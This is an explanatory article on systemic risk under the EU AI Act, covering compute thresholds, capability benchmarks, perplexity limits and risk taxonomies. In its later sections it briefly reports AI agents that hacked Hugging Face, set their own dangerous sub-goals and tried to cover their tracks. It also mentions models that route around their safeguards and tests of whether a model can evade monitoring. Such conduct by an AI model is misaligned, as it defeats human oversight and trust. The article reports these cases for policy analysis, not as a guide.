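# Systemic risk and lifecycle oversight of general-purpose AI

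## What systemic risk and lifecycle oversight mean

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks competently and that companies can build into many products. Examples include the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies develop the most capable models, and hospitals, banks, software firms and public offices build on them. A flaw in one model, or one person's misuse of it, can therefore cause harm far beyond the company that made it.

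The European Union has written the most detailed rules for this situation. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places extra duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". They must assess and limit that risk over a model's whole lifecycle, from the start of training to retirement. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes step by step how they can do so. Economists had already used the term "systemic risk" for decades with a different meaning, and several disputes about the EU's rules stem from that difference.

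### Models and systems

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, uses the amount of training computation as a first indication of whether a model is general-purpose. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model with a narrow set of skills does not qualify, however much computation was used to train it. For example, a model that learns from a broad range of internet text is general-purpose, but one trained with just as much computation that can only transcribe speech, play chess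 or forecast the weather is not.

The EU AI Act also distinguishes models from AI systems. Under *Recital 97* (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles), a model becomes an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT was a system that let people type questions to the model GPT-3.5. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose a more exact distinction for neural networks in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They define the model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use those numbers). The system is the model plus everything else, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. AI agents, which carry out actions such as calling other software, are usually systems that contain a general-purpose model, so the European Commission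 applies the rules for both models and systems to them.

Different companies may own the model and the rest of the system, so someone has to decide which company is responsible for a failure. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, 43 of "AI model", and no settled boundary between the two. Two of their cases show why the boundary matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, and let the service return after its developer, OpenAI,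 added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the personal data may well have stayed in the model.

### Systemic risk in finance

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads through connected institutions and disables the whole system. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the idea to studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, when local bank failures cascaded through the financial system. A much-cited definition by the economists Kaufman and Scott describes it as the chance that a whole system breaks down, not just one of its parts. After the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz emphasized how one event triggers a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. EU financial law also requires that the disruption be capable of seriously harming the internal market and the real economy.

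A risk is systemic when it comes from the connections between parts of a system. For example, a bank that looks sound on its own books can fail because it lent to an unsound bank, or because it holds the same bad asset as other banks.

Some researchers now apply this reasoning to AI directly. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) begins with a single AI agent and adapts a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the money lost in a default, times the amount at stake. For an agent this becomes:

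expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can affect. A firm can use the formula to manage its own agent, but the formula cannot show whether many agents will fail together. Suppose a hundred banks each have a 1% chance of a breakdown on a given day. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all hundred happen at once is 1 in 10^200. If they can only come from a fault in one model that all the banks share, the chance is 1 in 100. The expected number of breakdowns is one in either case, so a supervisor who only added up the banks' separate estimates would see no difference. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many users fail at once because they rely on the same component. The monograph's later chapters add cascades, in which each harmful event raises the chance of more, and derive the point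 past which a cascade sustains itself.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition, in Article 3(65), starts from the model's abilities. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions.

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that equal or surpass those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
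- It can spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies that runs from a model's developer to the people who use the finished product.

The Act calls a model in this class a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. A provider must treat its model as a systemic-risk model if training used more than a set amount of computation, unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The standard for this class rises as the technology advances, because "most advanced" is relative.

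A risk can meet this definition without meeting the financial one. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the example of lowering barriers to chemical or biological weapons. Suppose a leading model, working as its developers built it, gives one malicious person the expertise they lacked to make a pathogen. The harm could be vast and would depend on an ability that weaker models don't have, but it would not involve one institution's failure causing another's.

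A mediocre model can produce the reverse case. Suppose most banks in a country screen payments with the same small, ageing language model, and a faulty update makes it block legitimate transfers everywhere on the same morning. Wages and invoices go unpaid, and healthy firms run out of cash. A central banker would call this systemic risk, but it fails the first condition of Article 3(65) because it is not specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues warn that a test based on training computation may miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch huge models that hardly anyone has built into anything.

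The Commission has some room to close the gap because it can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. It conceded in its 2024 document that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this goes far enough, because the criteria for designation are still tied to the most advanced models. If the banks' payment filter were a specialised program with no general abilities, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models would not apply to it.

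The words "specific to" are also a problem. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a commentary on the provisional text of the law, compares them with the risks that OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers had already found most of those risks in smaller models. The new risk was that GPT-4, when linked to other systems, could find risky alternatives to things its own safeguards blocked. On a strict reading, the definition would therefore exclude much of what worries people about advanced models. The Commission reads it more broadly and counts discrimination and disinformation at scale among its examples. Hacker and colleagues ask why, if those harms count, they count only when they come from the most advanced models.

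*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) makes the opposite criticism, that the AI Act's concept of systemic risk is broader than the financial one. Financial systemic risk arises within a network of institutions, and economists have well-documented crises to study. The Act also covers harm from a model's interaction with society, such as damage to democratic processes, which is diffuse and so far largely speculative. Both criticisms seem partly right, because the Act recognizes fewer sources of risk than finance does but a much wider range of harms.

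Market concentration, in which many users depend on a few suppliers, is closer to the financial sense of systemic risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts it as a systemic risk only if it meets certain conditions, including that it could impair all or part of a sector and that it arises from the AI itself rather than from market structure in general.

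### How the category entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It banned some uses, regulated "high-risk" ones such as hiring or border control, and left most of the rest alone. A model that can serve almost any use had no obvious place in that scheme. The national governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, first excluded general-purpose AI and later extended some of the high-risk duties to it. They settled their position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. Under that position, a model's developer could have avoided the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had spread, the European Parliament voted for duties on all "foundation models", the term then in use.

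The deal negotiators reached on the AI Act on 8 December 2023 introduced systemic risk as a new category. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, they took the structure from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which sets basic duties for every platform and heavier ones for very large platforms. The AI Act likewise sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk.

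The AI Act adapted the concept of systemic risk loosely from the Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act sets its threshold by audience size, at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and lists four kinds of systemic risk without defining the term. The AI Act defines it and sets its threshold mainly by capability. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. Carey objects that the systemic-risk category, a late addition to the AI Act, broke with the graded approach of the rest of the Act, since a model either poses systemic risk or does not.

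A July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act kept the definitions of general-purpose model and systemic risk. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown.

### The lifecycle

The Commission's 2025 guidelines start the lifecycle at the large pre-training run, the main training on a large body of data that gives a model its general abilities. Small experimental runs before that do not count. Everything the provider then does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. The guidelines name three stages, which overlap in practice:

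- development, which covers the pre-training run and later refinement such as fine-tuning for particular skills;
- market availability, which begins when the provider first supplies the model in the EU, whether as a download, through an online interface or inside its own product;
- use, the period in which other companies and the public run it.

The guidelines set no end point. In practice the end is retirement, when the provider withdraws the model from service.

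The Commission chose this broad reading because developers rarely finish one model and then build the next from scratch. They compress models, merge them, train small ones on the output of large ones, and update them after release. A provider must therefore keep its documentation current and assess systemic risk through continuous lighter checks, with thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

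Under this reading, two releases that descend from the same pre-training run by the same provider are legally one model, even if the provider advertises the second as new. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a release that looks new may still get the later deadline. Outsiders may be unable to tell which deadline applies, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training. The Commission defends the rule as providing legal certainty "for now", while nobody can say which changes to a model are large enough to make it a different model.

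### Who acts, and under what rules

The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models puts duties only on providers, so an employer that buys licences for its staff to use an existing model has no duties under that chapter.

A downstream provider builds another company's model into its own AI system, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. It depends on that company's documentation to know what the model can and cannot do, and it is responsible for the finished system under separate rules. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of systemic-risk models, not to AI systems. Carey sees a gap here, because harm usually appears in a system, and a system outside the Act's high-risk categories may escape serious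 oversight.

External evaluators are testers who are independent of the provider. Recital 114 of the EU AI Act allows both internal testing and independent external testing. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to give enough external evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the providers. National authorities have no power of their own to enforce the general-purpose chapter. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can alert it to models that should be designated. Safety institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. They have no enforcement role under the AI Act, but signatories of the Code consult guidance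 from the institutes' international network when identifying risks.

The AI Act is binding law across the EU, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers that break it. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and providers can either sign it to show that they comply with the Act or show this by other adequate means. US state laws, such as California's 2025 law for developers of the most advanced models, bind the companies they cover under a single state's authority. Voluntary commitments, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy of the developer Anthropic, are promises that a company writes for itself and can change.

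## Deciding which models are covered

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to a provider only if its model is general-purpose and belongs to the systemic-risk class that Article 51 defines. Both criteria rely heavily on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for classing a model as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that fewer models qualify under the higher number. A broadly capable model below the threshold may still fall under the rules.

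### How Article 51 works

A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". It also belongs if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The article specifies no benchmark or passing score. In practice, the compute threshold mostly determines which models are covered, because a provider can calculate training compute from its own plans before training starts.

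The usual approximation for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training run. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so N counts the active ones. For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

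6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model crosses the EU's threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through training. It would need about 42 trillion to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. The formula covers only the main training run. Recital 111 of the Act also counts compute used in later work to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, so the legal total would be higher.

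Under Article 52, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of knowing that it will. In the example, the provider chose the model's size and the amount of data in advance, so it would have to notify the Commission before training ended. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that have signed the Code of Practice must also confirm their Framework, the standing document on how they assess and limit systemic risk, within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release.

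A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Article 52 requires it to show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. According to Freshfields, the arguments have to demonstrate that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. On that reading, the provider would have to show that its model's capabilities are well below those of the most advanced models, and arguing that good safeguards make a very capable model harmless would not be enough. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model is still classified as presenting systemic risk.

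The Commission can designate models that the presumption misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider: the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, reach in the EU market and number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider with new and objective reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

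A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new one. Under the guidelines, this is presumed to happen when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train on about 5 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens would use one five-thousandth of that. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

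Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the general duties unless they carry systemic risk. A provider therefore cannot avoid Article 51 by publishing its model's parameters.

| Training compute | Source of the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Commission guidelines | With language, image or video generation, suggests that a model is general-purpose |
| 10^25 FLOP | AI Act, Article 51 | Creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities |
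| One third of the original model's compute | Commission guidelines | Makes the company that modifies a model a provider |
| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Brings a model within the definition of a "frontier model" |

### Is training compute a good yardstick?

California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. The EU's is ten times lower, at 10^25. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still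 lists 10^25 and shows no amendment.

In July 2025, the chairs appointed by the European Commission to draft the Code's safety chapter warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold would soon cover models far from the frontier. They had written the chapter assuming that about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one provider can release many models. The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold, set up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore capability-based criteria, and state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

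If the threshold is not raised, much depends on the procedure for contesting coverage. The AI Office could have a great many files to handle, and its safety unit had only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* report summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Figures from Anthropic make raising the compute threshold a less attractive fix. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of its training progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP. A forum post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes training after the main run and that many of the models used "considerably less".

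If the Commission had set its threshold at 10^26 to match the American laws, the presumption would not have covered most of these models. California's SB 53 already excludes them from its definition of a frontier model. Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53, because "most" leaves room for its largest models to be above the threshold, as a reply to backslashN notes. But duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover the smaller ones, however capable.

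Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Matching the example model's abilities would then take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two, by which point it would fall below the EU's threshold. Whether the rule should still cover such a model depends on the rule's purpose. Because the Act's standard rises with the frontier, an old level of ability should drop out of the class as newer models surpass it. But if that level was enough to help someone build a weapon, it still is, and more companies can now afford to train a model that reaches it.

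A single compute threshold therefore can't track both how advanced models are and how dangerous they are. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, because a regulator can get the figure before a model exists, but it is weak evidence of what the finished model can do. The Act partly allows for this. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold, still meets Article 51's capability test if it matches the best models. But it isn't presumed to meet that test, so someone has to notice the model and test it. SB 53 has no comparable way to cover a model below its compute threshold.

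### Capability and safety benchmarks

The most direct alternative is to test the model. The Commission can add benchmarks to Article 51 by delegated act. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) considers which benchmarks would help and argues that high capability is not the same as high risk. A model with middling scores on general tests may still be good at assisting a cyberattack. A test built to check whether a model can supply dangerous biological information would reveal an ability that a general reasoning benchmark might miss.

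Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" that combines a capability threshold with safety benchmarks. These benchmarks measure how readily a model produces particular harms, such as those in the four risk categories the Code singles out. To limit the cost, only models that cross the capability threshold, or that their providers intend for high-risk fields, would undergo the most rigorous tests. These tests include red-teaming, in which human experts try to provoke harmful behaviour.

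The cost-saving step brings back part of the problem because it can miss a model that is middling overall but unusually capable of one kind of harm. Such a model would fall below the capability threshold, and if its provider had no high-risk use in mind, nobody would run the expensive test that could expose it. A cheap first round of safety tests for all general-purpose models would catch some of these models, but only those whose harms cheap tests can detect.

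The tests also vary in quality. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests fairly mature and those for harmful manipulation still at an early stage. One survey found 144 safety evaluations, but many cover a very narrow point, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Developers can also tune a model to a known set of questions, so AILuminate, a set of safety tests from MLCommons, keeps some of its prompts private. Nobody can run a benchmark on a model that does not exist yet, so benchmarks cannot replace compute as the trigger for early notification.

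### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist put forward a measure that becomes available after the main training run but before the model is finished. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

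loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token T)]

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and lower values of both are better. Unlike compute, these measures reflect improvements in algorithms as well as larger training runs.

Pachocki wants developers to pace AI development by agreeing on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not crossing them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. These limits would be voluntary and would not legally classify models. However, Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to add indicators for classification, and perplexity is a candidate.

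The main weakness of loss as a measure of ability is that it covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards and teaches a model to solve problems and write code, does not affect it. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The index scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps mean little, but the order of GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to explain if loss alone determines ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference on OpenAI's own graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

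The reverse has happened too. According to Radar Digital, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability have not sped up to match. Researchers disagree on why.

Loss is also difficult to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the page into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. The companies also measure loss on different texts, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026),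 in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies could manipulate perplexity. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they might need to inspect the training data and algorithms, and retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It may be unclear whether some changes, such as a switch to a different training objective, count as cheating. Larsen and colleagues also warn that under a limit on perplexity, companies would keep discovering better algorithms and could catch up quickly once the limit was lifted. They still think the proposal would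 do more good than harm, though they would prefer to combine it with limits on algorithmic progress.

According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that a limit on the first stage alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring safety problems of its own. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model's abilities and of whether it can evade monitoring with measures of how much AI contributes to building new AI, and would have independent evaluators inside the laboratories. This would give a fuller picture than a single number, but it requires far more judgement, and a provider could dispute each part. For classification, perplexity seems most useful as a warning sign that the AI Office should look at a model the compute threshold has missed.

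### Reach

The number of people who use a model is one indicator of the harm it could do, whatever its abilities. The Digital Services Act sets its threshold by number of users, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Act, as Uuk reported in October 2026.

Uuk summarizes an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface. She sees the Digital Services Act as the main law for risks that arise from ChatGPT's design and use, such as risks to elections, fundamental rights and minors. The AI Act is still necessary because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how companies build or train models. A provider's AI Act documents can inform the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act requires, but cannot replace it. Böswald's main concern is that two separate teams in the Commission enforce the two laws, and she recommends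 that the teams connect their assessments.

Reach is a somewhat awkward test for models. OpenAI can replace the model behind the ChatGPT service without changing the number of users. A model may also reach millions of people through other companies' products while its provider has only a few thousand registered customers. Reach builds up after release, too late for any duty that should apply during training, and a test based on it would miss a dangerous tool with a few hundred expert users. It is useful in cases like the ageing payments model in the earlier banking example, which is dangerous because so many institutions depend on it. Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider reach when it designates a model, which is probably the right role for it.

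### ESM3 and the meaning of "generality"

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so a specialised model can fall outside it however great the risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Biologists can use it to design new proteins step by step. The three models have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, but the company offers the larger two only through an online interface with safety filters.

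Qureshi and colleagues compare ESM3's abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from the first intention to the release of a pathogen. They judge that the model could make it easier to design the agent, learn from tests, build it and turn it into a weapon, which are four of the seven steps. These ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, and other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. But if the ratings are even roughly right, ESM3 could lower barriers to weapons development, a concern the Act itself mentions.

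Whether ESM3 is covered depends on whether many tasks within one field count as "a wide range of distinct tasks". ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and label functions, all within protein biology. Recital 98 supports including it, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from the rest), as general. Recital 99 weighs against inclusion, because its examples are models that produce text, audio, images or video. The Commission's guidelines are also against including ESM3, which does not generate human language. They exclude models of "physical systems" as well as weather models. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a range of abilities.

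Qureshi and colleagues also state that even the smallest ESM3 model exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but this looks like a mistake. They report 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens for that model, and 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, one fifteenth of the threshold. The higher figure fits the 98-billion-parameter model much better. The correction makes the gap wider than they describe, because the version that anyone can download would fail the guidelines' compute test as well as the language test.

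Annex XIII offers some support for including ESM3 because it lists biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission may consider. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. But the phrase could equally refer to a broad model that handles both text and sequences, so it does not settle what "general-purpose" means.

One proposal is for the Commission to read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 now, while also revising its guidelines to either drop the language requirement or accept generality within one field. The Commission can revise the guidelines alone, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could therefore challenge the designation. A test of generality within one field would also need clear limits, or it might cover the weather models that the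 guidelines now exclude.

Parliament and the Council could instead amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be the most robust solution but probably the slowest. Qureshi and colleagues also consider adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Those controls would cover transfers abroad, but not misuse by someone already inside the EU.

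## Identifying the systemic risks

The provider of a systemic-risk model has to work out which large-scale harms the model could cause. The AI Act defines systemic risk, and Recital 110 gives examples such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes, but the Act contains no complete list. Researchers, governments and the drafters of the Code of Practice have made their own lists. The choice of list matters because a provider will mostly test for the risks it has identified.

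### Thirteen categories from academic research

The broadest list comes from a literature review. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, searched three academic databases for documents that combined a term for AI with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" or "societal impact". The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened all of these, settled their disagreements by discussion and checked 112 more closely. They kept 86, from which they derived 13 categories:

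- Control: AI acts against human interests, for example because its goals differ from those its developers intended.
- Democracy: democratic processes and trust in institutions erode.
- Discrimination: AI creates or worsens inequality and bias on a large scale.
- Economy: jobs disappear, wealth becomes more unequal or the financial system becomes unstable.
- Environment: AI adds to pollution and climate change.
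- Fundamental rights: people lose rights and freedoms on a large scale.
- Governance: AI is too complex and changes too fast for regulators to oversee it well.
- Harms to non-humans: animals suffer on a large scale, or developers create AI that can suffer.
- Information: AI distorts communication and the ways people come to know things.
- Irreversible change: social structures, culture and relationships suffer lasting damage.
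- Power: whoever controls AI gains concentrated military, economic or political power.
- Security: cyberwarfare, arms races and geopolitical instability threaten countries.
- Warfare: AI amplifies the effects or failures of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

The review also lists 50 sources of risk, meaning factors that contribute to harm. Some are properties of a model, such as its ability to persuade. Others come from outside the model, such as rivalry between countries or dependence on particular providers.

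A review like this shows what academics consider dangerous, so it is useful as a checklist. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that safety engineers use such lists to reduce the chance of overlooking something. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their own catalogue of risk sources for that purpose and warn that it is not exhaustive.

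A literature review can't show how likely or how severe a risk is. Uuk and colleagues deliberately did not judge plausibility, so AI that can suffer has the same standing in their list as cyberwarfare. Counting the papers on each topic would not help much, because it would measure academic attention. Their results also depended on the search terms, which could have missed a careful study of bias in hiring software that never used a phrase such as "societal harm".

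The overlap between the 13 categories and the AI Act's examples is weak evidence that those examples are the right ones, because Uuk and colleagues took some of their search terms from the Act and used its definition and examples to organise the results.

The categories also describe different kinds of things. "Governance" refers to a failure to prevent harm, while "irreversible change" refers to how long a harm lasts. A provider that worked through the categories one at a time would count some dangers twice and still have to decide what to test. Uuk and colleagues add that most systemic harms build up gradually from many causes, more like climate change than a sudden accident. Such harms are hard to find by testing a single model.

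### The International AI Safety Report

Governments set up the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarise research published before December 2025 and describe eight risks in three groups:

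- malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks;
- malfunctions: reliability challenges and loss of control;
- systemic risks: labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

The report uses "systemic" for risks that result from widespread use of very capable AI across society and the economy, and notes in a footnote that the AI Act uses the word differently. A large cyberattack can therefore be a systemic risk under the Act but fall under "malicious use" in the report.

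The report weighs the evidence for each risk, which the literature review does not do. It finds that scams and fake intimate images are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common they are. It finds no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. It also reports that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and that a small minority of them show signs of growing lonelier.

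The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the first, from January 2025, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where scientific understanding is weakest, and leave broader concerns to bodies such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. That panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, covers seven domains, including human rights, the environment and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The lack of a chapter on discrimination in the 2026 safety report therefore reflects a division of labour, not a judgement about how serious discrimination is.

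Concentration of power has no chapter in the 2026 edition either, although a foreword by India's technology minister mentions it. *Governing General Purpose AI*, an earlier Stiftung Neue Verantwortung paper by Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert, gave it much more prominence. The paper sorted nine risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. The first systemic risk was the centralisation of economic power, which arises because a few companies develop the models on which everyone else builds.

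Some of the report's judgements became outdated quickly. In February 2026 it stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports that the agents started from a seemingly harmless task, set dangerous sub-goals of their own and tried to cover their tracks. The hack may not meet the report's full definition, but it is a reason to revisit the judgement. The series' two interim updates, *First key update* and *Second key update* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), are older than the 2026 edition, so a provider also needs newer evidence.

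### The Code's two routes

Companies that sign the Code of Practice identify systemic risks under Commitment 2 of its *Safety and Security Chapter*. They must combine a fixed list of risks with their own search for others.

The fixed list contains four "specified" risks, which a signatory must assess for every systemic-risk model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model makes an attack or accident with such materials possible, for example by making a weapon much easier to develop.
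- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: someone can use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

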